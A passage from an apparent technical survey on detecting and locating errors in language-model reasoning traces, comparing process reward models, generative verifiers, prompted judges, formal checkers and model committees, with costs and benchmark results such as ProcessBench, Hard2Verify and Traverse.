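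The success rate of rollouts also depends on the earlier steps, so a valid step after a mistake can get a low label. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by dividing the success rate after a step by the rate before it, and labels the step correct if the ratio is at least 0.8. If a false step cuts the success rate from 75% to 25%, its ratio is 0.33 and it is labelled wrong. A valid next step that leaves the rate at 25% has a ratio of 1 and is labelled correct. If the rate reaches zero, every later step is labelled wrong.

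The ratio needs many more rollouts than a hard label. Suppose the measured rate before a step is 75% and the step doesn't change the true rate. With eight rollouts, the measured ratio would fall below 0.8 by chance about 11% of the time, and the step would get a wrong label. With 64 rollouts, this would happen less than 1% of the time. Zhao, Liu and colleagues use 32 to 128 rollouts per step, with the most on the hardest problems.

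*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a similar rule to train a PRM for a programming task. At the first step, or after the success rate has fallen to zero, there is no earlier rate to compare with, so the rule requires a success rate of at least 50%. A manual check of 450 step labels led to 46 corrections, or about 10%.

As a second safeguard, Zhao, Liu and colleagues have a language model judge the same steps, and they discard the whole solution if the judge and the rollouts disagree on any step. This removes about 51% of the candidates and leaves 23,000 training examples. The remaining labels are probably cleaner, but the discarded solutions probably include many of the subtle cases that are most important for training a detector.

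These rollout methods all require a known final answer for every training problem. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains a PRM for answering questions with a search engine, has a language model write the step labels directly. When the researchers labeled 50 traces themselves, their labels matched the model's 84% of the time. Whatever the method, roughly one in ten of the automatic labels used to train a PRM is wrong, and sometimes more.

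### Generative verifiers

A generative verifier writes out its reasoning about a step before it gives a verdict. GenPRM, the verifier built by Zhao, Liu and colleagues, handles each step as follows:

1. It reads the question, the steps so far and its own checks of the earlier steps.
2. It writes an analysis of the new step and a short Python program to test it.
3. A computer runs the program and adds the output to the text.
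4. The model answers "Yes" or "No". The probability it gives to "Yes" is the score for the step.

The verifier can use the extra computation to recalculate a result, whereas a scoring model has to detect an error immediately. Python also does the arithmetic instead of the language model, and its output is reliable if the program performs the right calculation. A person or another model can read the analysis to see why the verifier flagged a step.

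Zhao, Liu and colleagues also used the same steps and labels to train a version that answers "Yes" or "No" immediately. It did significantly worse than GenPRM on *ProcessBench*, so cleaner labels don't account for all of GenPRM's gain. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra computation, because only GenPRM also learned from analyses written by QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model.

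A generative verifier can repeat its check with different random choices and average the scores. If each check independently catches an error 70% of the time, a majority of five catches it 84% of the time. At 40% per check, the majority catches it only 32% of the time, so voting makes a weak verifier worse. Repeated checks by the same model are also not fully independent. Voting still helped GenPRM overall, and its 7-billion-parameter version beat a scoring model ten times its size on *ProcessBench*.

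Running code can't catch an error in the plan unless the program tests the plan. Every equation in the wrong solution to the duck problem was true, so the verifier would have to detect in its written analysis that nothing in the question calls for multiplying 16 eggs by 3. GenPRM also has a weakness in that it uses its own earlier checks, so a mistaken check of step 2 can affect its judgment of step 3.

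*ScalePRM* (2025) trains one verifier that lists only verdicts and another that writes a rationale before each verdict. Both cover all the steps in one output, so a verifier can write a check of every step without a separate call for each. ThinkPRM, another generative verifier, reasons at length before giving its verdicts. According to the survey by Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, it needs only a limited number of step labels for training.

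### Prompted judges

A prompted judge is a general-purpose model with instructions for checking a trace, and it needs no special training. In *Reasoning Jury*, by researchers at Amazon, the judge gets the question, the final answer and the trace with numbered steps in one call. It returns a list of defects, each with the step numbers, an explanation, a severity from neutral to fatal, and a quotation from the trace. Its instructions are to rate how specific each criticism is, from 1 to 5, and drop any rated below 4.

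One trace for an olympiad problem contained the false claim that, apart from r = 1, all the roots of rᵏ + rᵏ⁻¹ + … + r − k = 0 have absolute value less than 1. The judge gave k = 2 as a counterexample, where the left side factors into (r − 1)(r + 2), so −2 is also a root. A reader can check this in a few seconds, whereas a low score from a PRM would leave the reader to find the counterexample.

A judge that checks the whole trace in a single call can use later steps to interpret earlier ones, but it can also skip steps. On Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to hard competition problems with human step labels, 82% of the steps that Claude Opus 4.6 flagged were wrong, but it found only 62% of the wrong steps. Asking GPT-5.4 for a verdict on every step, with a simpler prompt, did not clearly help. It scored 85.3, against 83.9 with the defect list, and the difference is within the margin of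 error.

The alternative is to check each step in a separate call, which gives the judge one narrow question at a time. But if each call includes all the text so far, the total number of tokens processed grows roughly with the square of the trace's length. In one of the Amazon experiments, Nemotron 3 Super, an open model from Nvidia, wrote traces averaging about 154 steps and 13,000 tokens. Checking such a trace step by step would mean processing about a million tokens, not counting the instructions, instead of the 13,000 needed for a single call. A system can avoid most of this by storing the processed text between calls, or by including only the earlier steps that the current one uses.

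Judges can also work with or without a reference solution. A reference makes checking easier, but a monitor rarely has one, because a system that already has a correct solution has little need for the trace. Accuracy measured with a reference is therefore a poor guide to accuracy in monitoring. Judging steps by their similarity to a reference can also penalise a valid alternative route. When Peiyi Wang and colleagues tested two older methods that accept a step only if it matches something in a reference solution, both were about 75% accurate at best, compared with 85% for rollouts from a model of similar size. A capable language model should compare steps more intelligently, but it still has to judge steps that have no counterpart in the reference.

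### Formal checkers

A formal checker translates the trace into a language that a computer can check. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language with four kinds of step. A "compute" step contains an executable expression, an "assume" step takes a premise from the question, a "deduce" step draws a conclusion from named earlier steps, and a "conclude" step gives the answer. The correct duck solution would need two compute steps, `eggs_left = 16 - 3 - 4` and `income = eggs_left * 2`.

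The system then runs several checks:

- Every premise that a step names must come from the question or an earlier step.
- The program runs each compute step and compares the result with the value in the trace.
- Conditions that must always hold, such as "the robot never enters a blocked cell", have to be true after every step, and conditions on the goal have to be true at the end.
- A language model checks each deduction in its own call, which contains only the premises, the rule and the claim.
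- A final call checks that the answer follows from the established claims.

The mechanical part is therefore as reliable as ordinary code, but its coverage depends on the task. A program could check 80.7% of the compute steps in competition mathematics and 62% to 71% in robot planning. In a test about family relationships in short stories, it could check 2.8%, so the language model did almost all the checking.

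When Zhong and colleagues had a language model also do the mechanical checks, instead of a program, accuracy after repair fell from 90.0% to 83.3% in competition mathematics, a difference of two problems out of 30. In robot planning, with 100 problems at each map size, accuracy fell from 91% to 84% on medium maps and from 82% to 77% on large ones, but the language model did as well as the program on small maps. Executable checks seem to help most when there is a lot to keep track of.

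The translation is the weak point of this approach. The language model that does it can leave out a condition that the trace violates, or correct a mistake without flagging it. To reduce this risk, VeryTrace translates in two stages. In the first, a model lists the facts, assumptions and conditions from the question without access to the trace. In the second, another model is given that list and translates the trace.

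This helped in robot planning, where accuracy was 94.7% with two stages and 88.4% with one. In the other two tests, the differences were too small to mean much. The instructions for the second stage also partly undo the separation, because they tell the model to add any further assumptions in the trace to the list. A false premise could therefore enter the context that the system later uses to check it.

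Zhong and colleagues also asked a language model to rate the faithfulness of translations from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.72 when the final verdict was right and 7.55 when it was wrong. They take this as evidence that better translation leads to better verification, but the gap is small and the rater may miss unfaithful translations. On *ProcessBench*'s grade-school problems, the full verifier accepted 9.7% of the faulty traces and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones. These error rates reflect the translation and the language-model checks as well as the code.

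Lean is a much stricter option because it is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every inference follows from its rules. Zhong and colleagues cite Safe, a system that translates finished mathematical reasoning into Lean to check it step by step. If Lean accepts a proof of the translated step, the translated statement is true, but the translation may not match the original step. For example, subtraction on natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so "3 − 5 = 0" is a theorem. A translator that chose the wrong type of number could therefore get a false step approved.

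A failed proof attempt is also hard to interpret. The step may be false, the translation may be wrong, or the prover may have missed a proof that exists. A system that flagged every failure would raise false alarms on difficult but valid steps. Zhong and colleagues argue that full formalisation is often impractical for questions with conditions stated in ordinary language, and that it requires expertise in each domain.

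Formal tools can also provide training labels. FOVER, described in the survey by Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, uses the solver Z3 and the proof assistant Isabelle to label steps for a PRM. The labels are accurate wherever the tools apply, and once trained, the PRM can check ordinary text without translating it into formal language. However, it may not learn to recognise errors that the tools can't express.

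### Committees of models

Different judges can catch different errors. *Reasoning Jury*, published in August 2026, has several judge models check a trace independently and then combines their lists of defects. In consolidation, one model reads the trace and all the lists, checks each reported defect and writes a final list. In deliberation, the models debate the reported defects in turns while a moderator chooses which model goes next and decides when to stop. The moderator's input includes the discussion but not the question or the trace, which is meant to keep it from becoming an extra judge.

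Two simpler rules need no further calls. The union flags every step that at least one model flagged, and a majority vote flags a step only if more than half did.

The researchers compared these rules on Hard2Verify, where solutions average about nine steps, of which about four are wrong. Their measure, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of wrong steps flagged and the share of correct steps passed. A step that only carries an earlier error forward also counts as wrong, so the scores don't show how well a committee finds the first error.

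| Committee | Best single member | Deliberation | Consolidation | Union | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five leading models, including GPT-5.4 | 83.9 | 84.4 | 83.2 | 81.5 | 75.0 |
| The same without GPT-5.4 | 73.7 | 81.7 | 81.3 | 82.0 | 70.5 |
| Five large open models | 69.4 | 80.2 | 78.8 | 79.3 | 59.3 |
| Five small and medium open models | 65.4 | 80.8 | 79.3 | 79.4 | 54.9 |

A committee adds almost nothing to GPT-5.4 but helps weaker models a great deal. Most of the gain comes from pooling the members' lists of errors, since the pooled list scores within about three points of deliberation in every row, which is about the margin of error. Majority voting is the worst rule because individual members find too few errors. The small and medium models each found between 34% and 50% of the wrong steps, and it was uncommon for three of the five to flag the same one.

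The five small and medium models tend to miss the same wrong steps. At least one model caught the error in 78.5% of those steps, compared with the roughly 93% expected if the models missed errors independently. Adding more models of the same kind would therefore probably bring diminishing returns.

A committee doesn't seem to need different models. Three separate runs of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, scored 82.3 after deliberation, compared with 67 to 69 for each run alone. Three runs of the weaker Qwen3.6-27B scored only 72.5. The gpt-oss committee still flagged about 14% of sound steps, as calculated from the published figures. If that rate held on long traces, it would produce many false alarms.

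The choice of moderator also matters, particularly in consolidation, where changing the moderator moved the score by about six points for the committees of open models. The benchmark scores only step numbers, so it doesn't test whether deliberation produces more accurate explanations than the union does. Better explanations would be the main reason to use deliberation.

### What checking costs

The designs make very different demands for each trace.

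| Design | Work for one trace |
|---|---|
| Scoring model | One pass over the text, with almost nothing to write |
| Generative verifier | A written check of every step, multiplied by the number of votes |
| Prompted judge, whole trace | One call |
| Prompted judge, step by step | One call per step |
| VeryTrace | Two translation calls, one call per deduction or assumption, one for the conclusion, and more for conditions that code can't test |
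| Committee of three, consolidation | Four calls |
| Committee of three, deliberation | About 11 calls |

*Reasoning Jury* reports the cost of three setups on Hard2Verify, using list prices from July 2026. One call to Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.396 per trace. Three runs of gpt-oss-120b cost $0.033 with consolidation and $0.062 with deliberation, and both scored higher than Opus. Deliberation used 7.6 times as many tokens as the Opus call, so the saving comes entirely from the lower price of gpt-oss-120b, which is $0.62 per million output tokens compared with $25 for Opus.

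About 92% of the cost of the Opus calls was for text the model wrote, including its reasoning. A scoring model avoids nearly all of that cost, so it is the natural choice for checking every trace or guiding a search among many candidates. Its main cost is producing the training labels before it is used. With eight rollouts per step, a ten-step solution needs about 80 continuations, and Peiyi Wang and colleagues labelled around 440,000 solutions.

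The compute VeryTrace needs rises in proportion to the number of steps, and its repair loop can repeat the whole process up to five times. Deliberation uses many tokens and is also slow, because each speaker has to wait for the previous one. *Reasoning Jury* recommends it mainly for work that can run offline. The figures above are for solutions of about nine steps, so a trace of 150 steps would take more compute under every design.

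## How accurately detectors find the first error

Researchers test detectors on traces in which people have marked the errors. Published scores range from under 10% to over 90%. Much of that spread comes from the length of the traces, the kind of task and the scoring rules, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing all three.

### An early test on simple tasks

In 2023, Tyen and colleagues built BIG-Bench Mistake, which they believed was the first dataset of this kind to go beyond mathematics. It contains 2,186 traces that PaLM 2 wrote for five tasks: sorting words, tracking objects as people swap them, logical deduction, multi-step arithmetic, and closing a string of brackets in the right order. The researchers chose tasks that PaLM 2 did badly and in which a layperson could recognise an error. For four of the tasks, at least three people labelled each trace, with agreement scores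 from 0.979 to 0.998. For the bracket task, a program did most of the labelling by comparing each step with the expected one.

Tyen and colleagues measured the localisation accuracy of five models with three kinds of prompt. These asked the model to read the whole trace and give one answer, to give only a yes or no on each step, or to write out a check of each step before its verdict. GPT-4 did best, averaging 52.87% over the five tasks when it gave only a yes or no on each step. It scored 39.80% on whole traces and 43.40% with written checks. PaLM 2 stayed below 25% with every kind of prompt.

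About 78% of the traces contain an error, so these averages are a poor measure of false alarms. Here are GPT-4's separate results for traces with and without errors.

| Task | Faulty traces, error located: whole / bare / written | Sound traces passed: whole / bare / written |
|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 28% / 39% / 31% | 88% / 82% / 59% |
| Swapped objects | 59% / 63% / 92% | 83% / 83% / 80% |
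| Logical deduction | 39% / 67% / 11% | 100% / 100% / 0% |
| Arithmetic | 42% / 42% / 45% | 53% / 47% / 27% |
| Brackets | 7% / 41% / 44% | 98% / 79% / 14% |

On the bracket task, GPT-4 raised a false alarm on 2% of sound traces when it read them whole, and on 86% when it wrote out a check of every step. (The logical deduction figures for sound traces rest on only six traces.) Tyen and colleagues suggest that every call to the model is another chance to flag something. The number of calls can't be the full explanation, because bare and written verdicts both take one call per step, and the written ones caused far more false alarms. The exception is the swapped objects task, where written checks located 92% of the errors and added almost no false alarms, perhaps because each step is a simple update that the model can redo.

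Tyen and colleagues also trained a much smaller version of PaLM 2 as a detector, training on four tasks at a time and testing on the fifth. It beat the large PaLM 2, prompted with whole traces, on four of the five tasks. On the brackets task, it scored 34% and the large model scored 11%. Its best score on any task was only 38%, but the result was an early sign that training might matter more than size.

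### Harder mathematics and longer traces

*ProcessBench* tests detectors on ordinary mathematical writing. Its 3,400 solutions cover 400 grade-school problems from GSM8K and 1,000 harder problems each from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues' counts imply that 48% of the GSM8K solutions and 24% of the Omni-MATH solutions contain no errors. A detector that never flagged anything would therefore have a localisation accuracy of 48% on GSM8K and 24% on Omni-MATH. Its F1 score, as the benchmark defines it, would be zero because it locates no errors.

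Many of the errors come early, at steps 0 to 3 in the two easier parts and steps 1 to 5 in the harder ones. A detector that favours early steps would benefit from this, but would lose that advantage on long traces with later errors.

In the first results, most process reward models (PRMs) did worse on the harder problems than suitably prompted general models. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview roughly matched GPT-4o but did worse than OpenAI's o1-mini. The quality of step labels still makes a large difference to PRMs. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a 9.2% improvement over an ordinary PRM in the same set-up. Even so, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had far more step-level training data, did best overall. A PRM trained on automatically generated "pseudo-labels" scored very low.

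*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Yiguo Wang, Ziyuan Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures for the GSM8K part. When DeepSeek-V3.2 read each trace in one pass, it located 81% of the errors and correctly passed 79% of the error-free traces. With Graph of Verification (GoV), which checks a trace block by block in order, it located 80% and passed 95%, for an F1 of 87. Checking block by block therefore reduced false alarms for DeepSeek-V3.2, the opposite of GPT-4's pattern in 2023. With the smaller Qwen2.5-32B, GoV raised false alarms slightly but located 68% of the errors, compared with 46% in one pass. The one-pass figures come from the benchmark's official leaderboard, so differences in prompting may explain some of the gap between the two methods.

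*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares benchmarks and reports that PRMBench (2025) has human step labels, but that its errors are artificial and it doesn't test whether detectors find the first one. Planting errors lets researchers control which kinds a benchmark covers, but a detector's success at finding them is weaker evidence of how well it will work in real use.

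DeltaBench has 1,236 long traces from reasoning models, covering science, mathematics, coding and general reasoning, with human labels on the faulty parts. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, acknowledges that the annotators' judgments may be subjective. Scores on DeltaBench remain low. In *Reasoning Jury*, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a balanced F1 of 58.4, and a committee of three gpt-oss-120b runs reached 61.5, about level with GPT-5.4.

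*Hard2Verify* (2025) uses leading models' solutions to recent olympiad problems, most of them open-ended. The mistakes in these solutions are likely to be subtle. GPT-5 scored 85.8 in the original tests, and GPT-5.4 showed no measurable gain in 2026, scoring 85.3 with the same prompt. The strongest process reward models scored between 35 and 60.

Since inherited errors also count as wrong, the 200 solutions contain about 780 wrong steps. A detector that flagged the first error in every faulty solution and nothing else would get a perfect score on *ProcessBench*, but its recall here would be at most 26%.

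A detector can also score well on individual steps but locate the first error poorly. Suppose a detector flags 84% of wrong steps and passes 84% of sound ones, and its mistakes are independent. If the first error is at step 5, the detector must pass four sound steps and then flag the fifth, which happens 42% of the time (0.84⁵). It would pass a sound nine-step trace only 21% of the time (0.84⁹). Real mistakes are not independent, so the actual figures could be higher or lower, but a balanced F1 of 84 doesn't imply that the detector will locate the first error 84% of the time.

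| Benchmark | Traces | What the detector must find | Strong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Mistake (2023) | 2,186 on five simple tasks | Exact first error, or none | GPT-4: 52.9% accuracy (2023) |
| *ProcessBench* (2024) | 3,400 maths solutions, grade school to olympiad | Exact first error, or none | DeepSeek-V3.2 with GoV: F1 of 87 on the easiest part (2026) |
| DeltaBench (2025) | 1,236 long traces in several fields | Every faulty part | Three gpt-oss-120b runs: balanced F1 of 61.5 (2026) |
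| *Hard2Verify* (2025) | 200 olympiad solutions | Every wrong step, including inherited errors | GPT-5: balanced F1 of 85.8 (2025) |

### Checking with the solution in hand

Theron tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 200 *ProcessBench* traces before using it to label data. Opus identified the exact step of the first error in 85 of 100 flawed traces and came within one step in 94. It correctly found no error in 97 of 100 sound traces. These results give an F1 of about 91 by the benchmark's measure. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the 85% exact-match rate is roughly 77% to 91%.

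Opus had the reference solution and the correct final answer for every problem, which makes the task much easier. If a trace ends in a different answer, Opus has good reason to believe that it contains an error and only needs to find where. In Theron's main experiment, Opus found an error in all but 32 of about 1,800 traces with wrong answers. The traces in the 200-item test also came only from GSM8K and MATH, the two easier parts. The test therefore supports using Opus to label traces of this kind when the answer is known, but it is much weaker evidence of how well a monitor would do with only the trace.

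*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested models on solutions from two datasets, VtG and PRM800K. The models struggled to locate the first error even when given the reference solution.

One reason may be that a reference solution can take different steps from the student's. Suppose a student solving the problem about Janet's 16 eggs writes "3 + 4 = 8 eggs used; 16 − 8 = 8 left; 8 × 2 = $16". The reference might read "16 − 3 = 13; 13 − 4 = 9; 9 × 2 = $18". Nothing in it corresponds to the student's first step, so a line-by-line comparison doesn't help much. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa and colleagues had the model first write a corrected version of the student's own solution, then used this version in place of the reference in their prompts, which improved localisation. For the egg problem, the corrected version would be "3 + 4 = 7; 16 − 7 =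 9; 9 × 2 = $18", which differs from the student's at the first step.

Opus 5.5 may be better at using a reference than the 2025 models were, but the two studies also used different problems and prompts. Theron didn't run Opus without the reference, so it's unknown how much the reference contributed to Opus's 85%.

### Where an error is made and where it shows

A detector that reads a trace from start to finish flags the first step it classifies as wrong, which may come after the first actual error. Yiguo Wang and colleagues give a medical example. The question asks what damages the islet cells of a ten-year-old boy with diabetes. Step 2 makes a causal claim that the evidence doesn't support. Steps 3 and 4 list plausible facts about genes and immune cells. Step 5 then refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells", which is wrong because furosemide is a drug and beta cells produce insulin. GoV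 flagged step 5, although the labelled first error is step 2.

A repair that cut this trace at step 5 would keep the unsupported claim. Wang and colleagues therefore propose Progression-aware Reasoning Origin (PRO), which uses later steps as evidence about earlier ones. It requires no training and works as follows:

1. A model checks whether each step follows from the question and the steps accepted so far. PRO rejects a step that fails.
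2. If the step passes, the model checks whether it gives a valid basis for the next step. A failure here is a "mismatch", and the fault could lie in either step.
3. For mismatches only, the model divides the two steps into smaller pieces and checks again. The earliest problem that remains is the point where the error shows.
4. The model lists up to five suspects from anywhere in the trace, including that point. It rewrites each suspect and tests whether the repaired step passes the checks.
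5. The model compares the suspects, using their order and the results of the rewrites, and names one as the origin.

Wang and colleagues also offer a formal argument. Let Iᵢ = 1 if step i passes the check against earlier steps, and Oᵢ = 1 if it passes the check against the next one. A forward checker stops at the smallest i with Iᵢ = 0. A checker that uses both tests stops at the smallest i with Iᵢ = 0 or Oᵢ = 0, which can never be later. This is true but weak, because the same holds for any second test, even a random one. The proof doesn't show that the earlier stop is correct. A step that follows from the question and sound earlier steps isn't an error, so a perfect forward checker would find the first error without the second test. Real checkers miss errors, and only experiments can show whether PRO catches the ones they miss.

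The experiments used the 400 GSM8K traces from *ProcessBench* and 450 medical traces, half of them with a planted error. Each cell gives GoV's score, then PRO's.

| Model | Word problems: errors located | Word problems: sound traces passed | Medical: errors located | Medical: sound traces passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68.1% → 68.1% | 94.8% → 94.3% | 27.6% → 40.0% | 81.8% → 71.1% |
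| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.0% → 76.8% | 97.4% → 90.7% | 28.9% → 38.2% | 80.4% → 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.7% → 80.7% | 95.3% → 95.3% | 33.8% → 42.2% | 59.1% → 48.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.6% → 70.5% | 93.3% → 92.8% | 12.4% → 27.1% | 88.4% → 86.7% |

On word problems, PRO adds little. Its largest gain is with Qwen2.5-72B, which locates 12 more errors but raises 13 more false alarms. On medical traces, every model locates many more errors with PRO but also raises more false alarms. The best of them still locates only 42% of the errors, and it wrongly flags half of the sound traces.

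The clearest support for the idea comes from an arithmetic task with an adjustable number of interdependent steps, or depth. At the shallowest setting, Llama-3.3-70B scored 99.4 with GoV and 98.4 with PRO. At the deepest, it scored 46.6 with GoV and 56.5 with PRO. This shift in PRO's favor is expected if errors in deeper problems pass through more steps before they become visible. But depth mattered far more than the choice of method, lowering both scores by more than 40 points.

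Wang and colleagues also tested PRO with parts removed, using Qwen2.5-32B on the word problems. Without the final comparison of suspects, F1 fell from 79.1 to 57.8, lower than the 68.6 of a version with no look ahead, no refinement and no comparison. Looking ahead seems to flag more suspect steps than it can rule out, so it needs the comparison to be useful. GoV, which only reads forward, scores about 79.3 with the same model, so the full PRO method performs about the same as GoV on this test.

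### Long agent runs

An agent is a program in which a language model acts through tools, for example by editing files or running commands. Each step of its trace has a thought, an action and an observation, which is what the environment returned. Rahman and colleagues built a benchmark called Traverse from 1,423 such runs containing 44,341 steps. The runs cover software repair (SWE-bench), work in a computer terminal (TerminalBench) and biological data analysis (BixBench), and the longest have 200 steps.

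The definition of an error is narrower than in the mathematics benchmarks. To qualify, a step must involve a decision that changes something, be wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time, and lead away from a solution, so a false remark with no consequences doesn't count. Two annotators independently looked for the first error in each run, and a third settled disagreements.

Six general models then read each run and named the first mistake. The table shows how often they found the exact step in faulty runs, followed by how often they came within three steps.

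| Judge | Software repair | Terminal work | Biological data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% / 45.8% | 29.9% / 53.2% | 57.9% / 81.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% / 30.7% | 32.2% / 54.2% | 50.0% / 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% / 17.3% | 24.6% / 41.9% | 39.5% / 76.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% / 48.7% | 32.3% / 53.5% | 63.2% / 79.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% / 31.5% | 27.7% / 46.8% | 36.8% / 84.2% |
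| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% / 32.4% | 22.7% / 39.9% | 52.6% / 84.2% |

Every judge found the exact step of the first error in less than a third of the faulty software runs and less than a third of the faulty terminal runs. The biology scores are higher, but they are based on 38 faulty runs that average 12 steps, compared with 28 steps for software and 35 for terminal work. Half of the first errors in the biology runs occur in the first few steps, so guessing the same early step every time would often be within three steps of the error.

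Rahman and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to length. This is plausible, but length and subject vary together in these figures, and the paper has only a placeholder for the comparison within each subject. The software runs are shorter on average than the terminal runs, yet most judges did worse on them. The first mistake comes later in the software runs, at a median of step 14 instead of step 7, which may matter more than total length.

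The paper also concludes that detecting whether a run contains an error is much easier than locating it, because the best ordinary F1 scores for detection are 70% for software, 88% for terminal work and 80% for biology. Most of these scores are less impressive given the base rates. A detector that flagged every run would get an F1 of about 86% in the terminal set, where 75% of the runs are faulty, and about 68% in software. The best judges score only two or three points higher. In biology the same detector would get 54%, so the judges there show skill.

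GPT-5.5 raised many false alarms, according to rates calculated from the published precision and recall. It flagged 82% of faulty software runs but also about 55% of sound ones. In terminal work, it flagged 98% of faulty runs and about 80% of sound ones. Opus 4.6 raised fewer false alarms in software, flagging about 17% of sound runs, but it caught only 32% of faulty ones. An overseer would struggle to use either as a monitor without further checks.

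#### A small trained verifier

Rahman and colleagues then trained their own detector, Scout, from a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters. They used 1,904 step-labelled runs from software and terminal work. Gemini 3 Flash was shown the labels and wrote an explanation for each, and the researchers kept only explanations whose verdicts matched every label. They trained Scout to imitate these explanations, then trained it further on the same runs with reinforcement learning.

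The choice of reward in the second stage shows how hard it is to train a detector when most steps are sound. If the reward were the average of recall on wrong steps and the pass rate on sound steps, a detector that approved everything would earn 0.5. Scout's reward for a faulty run multiplies the two rates instead:

reward = 0.7 × (share of sound steps passed × share of wrong steps flagged) + 0.3 if the overall verdict is right

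In a run with 26 sound steps and 4 wrong ones, a detector that flags two of the wrong steps and three of the sound ones scores 0.7 × (23/26 × 2/4) + 0.3, or about 0.61. A detector that approves every step on the same run scores 0. For a run with no wrong steps, the term in parentheses is 1 if the detector approves every step and 0 otherwise.

Rahman and colleagues report that Scout locates first mistakes better than the much larger judges, including in biology, which was not in its training data. But the paper's text gives no localisation score for Scout, so readers can't tell how large the improvement is. The scores it does give are for choosing among several attempts at the same task. On 89 terminal tasks, Scout's choices succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices and 81.8% for a single attempt by Opus 4.6. On 500 software tasks, Scout's choices succeeded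 78.0% of the time, compared with 77.4% for Gemini 3 Flash's choices, 75.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 75.6% for a single attempt by Opus 4.6.

These results are good for such a small model, but choosing the best attempt only requires comparing whole runs. A verifier could choose well by detecting signs of success at the end, without identifying where the failed runs went wrong. The claim that a small model can learn to locate errors is consistent with Tyen and colleagues' earlier result with PaLM 2, but it still needs support from published localisation figures.

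### Errors and disagreements in the labels

Wrong labels would keep even a perfect detector from scoring 100% on these benchmarks. Agreement between annotators gives a rough estimate of the highest possible score. If two annotators each find the true first error with probability p, independently, and rarely make the same mistake, they will agree about p² of the time. In the physics pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, annotators agreed on the exact step 43% of the time, so p would be about 66%. A perfect detector scored against one of those annotators would therefore score about 66%.

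In Traverse, the agreement between annotators was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was. These are values of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance agreement on the yes-or-no question were 50%, a kappa of 0.77 would mean that the annotators agreed on 88.5% of runs. Chance agreement on the location is probably lower, so actual agreement on it could be close to 73%. By the same rough calculation, each annotator would be right about 85% of the time, and the third annotator should make the labels more accurate than that. Label noise therefore can't explain why the best judge finds only 32% of first mistakes in terminal runs.

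Measured scores can also be too high. Rahman and colleagues discarded runs on which annotators couldn't resolve their disagreement, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. About 43% of the failed runs they collected had no single decisive mistake, because the failure built up gradually. The annotators of the biology runs could see suggestions from language models while they worked. They were told to verify every step themselves, but if the suggestions influenced them, judges that make similar choices would score too high.

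Label quality matters most where detectors already do well. In Theron's test, Opus 5.5 failed to locate 15 errors exactly, but in nine of those cases its answer was only one step away from the label. Careful readers may disagree about which of the two steps contains the error in some of these cases, and a further gain on the benchmark would then mean little. Checking this would require re-reading the traces.

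## What a flagged step says about the answer

An overseer usually wants to know whether the answer is right, but even a detector that located every first error would judge only the steps. A trace with a faulty step can still reach the right answer, as the word-sorting trace did despite its faulty fourth thought. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 15.3% of the solutions in *ProcessBench* contain a wrong step but end in the right answer. About two thirds of the benchmark's solutions contain an error, so nearly a quarter of the flawed solutions reach the right answer.

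### Errors that the answer does not use

Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, traced what happens to errors in longer traces. They collected 1,260 traces from five models on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), multiple-choice science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and debate topics. They then turned each trace into a graph:

1. A language model divides the trace into nodes, each of which is a sentence or a clause with its own function.
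2. It labels the function of each node, such as drawing an inference, announcing a plan, making an assumption, commenting on an earlier node or stating an answer.
3. For each node, a model lists the earlier nodes it depends on. The list should be the smallest set that is enough to judge the node.
4. A model judges whether each inference is valid, given the nodes up to two links back.
5. The links forward from each invalid node show whether any final answer depends on it.

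In the word-sorting trace, Thought 4 would become two nodes, one that correctly puts phone before ponderosa and one that drops hypochlorite. The final answer could depend on the first node and on Thought 2, which covers all four words. Nothing later would depend on the second node, so its error would count as unused.

For the three reasoning models, 79.6% of the errors in mathematics and science never connected to the final answer, 6.0% connected to a correct answer, and 14.4% connected to a wrong one. These figures are averages of the first six rows below.

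| Model | Task | Errors | Unused | Led to a right answer | Led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Mathematics | 123 | 79.7% | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mathematics | 215 | 89.3% | 3.7% | 7.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Mathematics | 61 | 63.9% | 3.3% | 32.8% |
| QwQ-32B | Science | 3,398 | 82.8% | 6.0% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Science | 2,928 | 86.4% | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 1,409 | 75.2% | 7.7% | 17.1% |
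| Qwen2.5-32B (not a reasoning model) | Mathematics | 83 | 33.7% | 3.6% | 62.7% |
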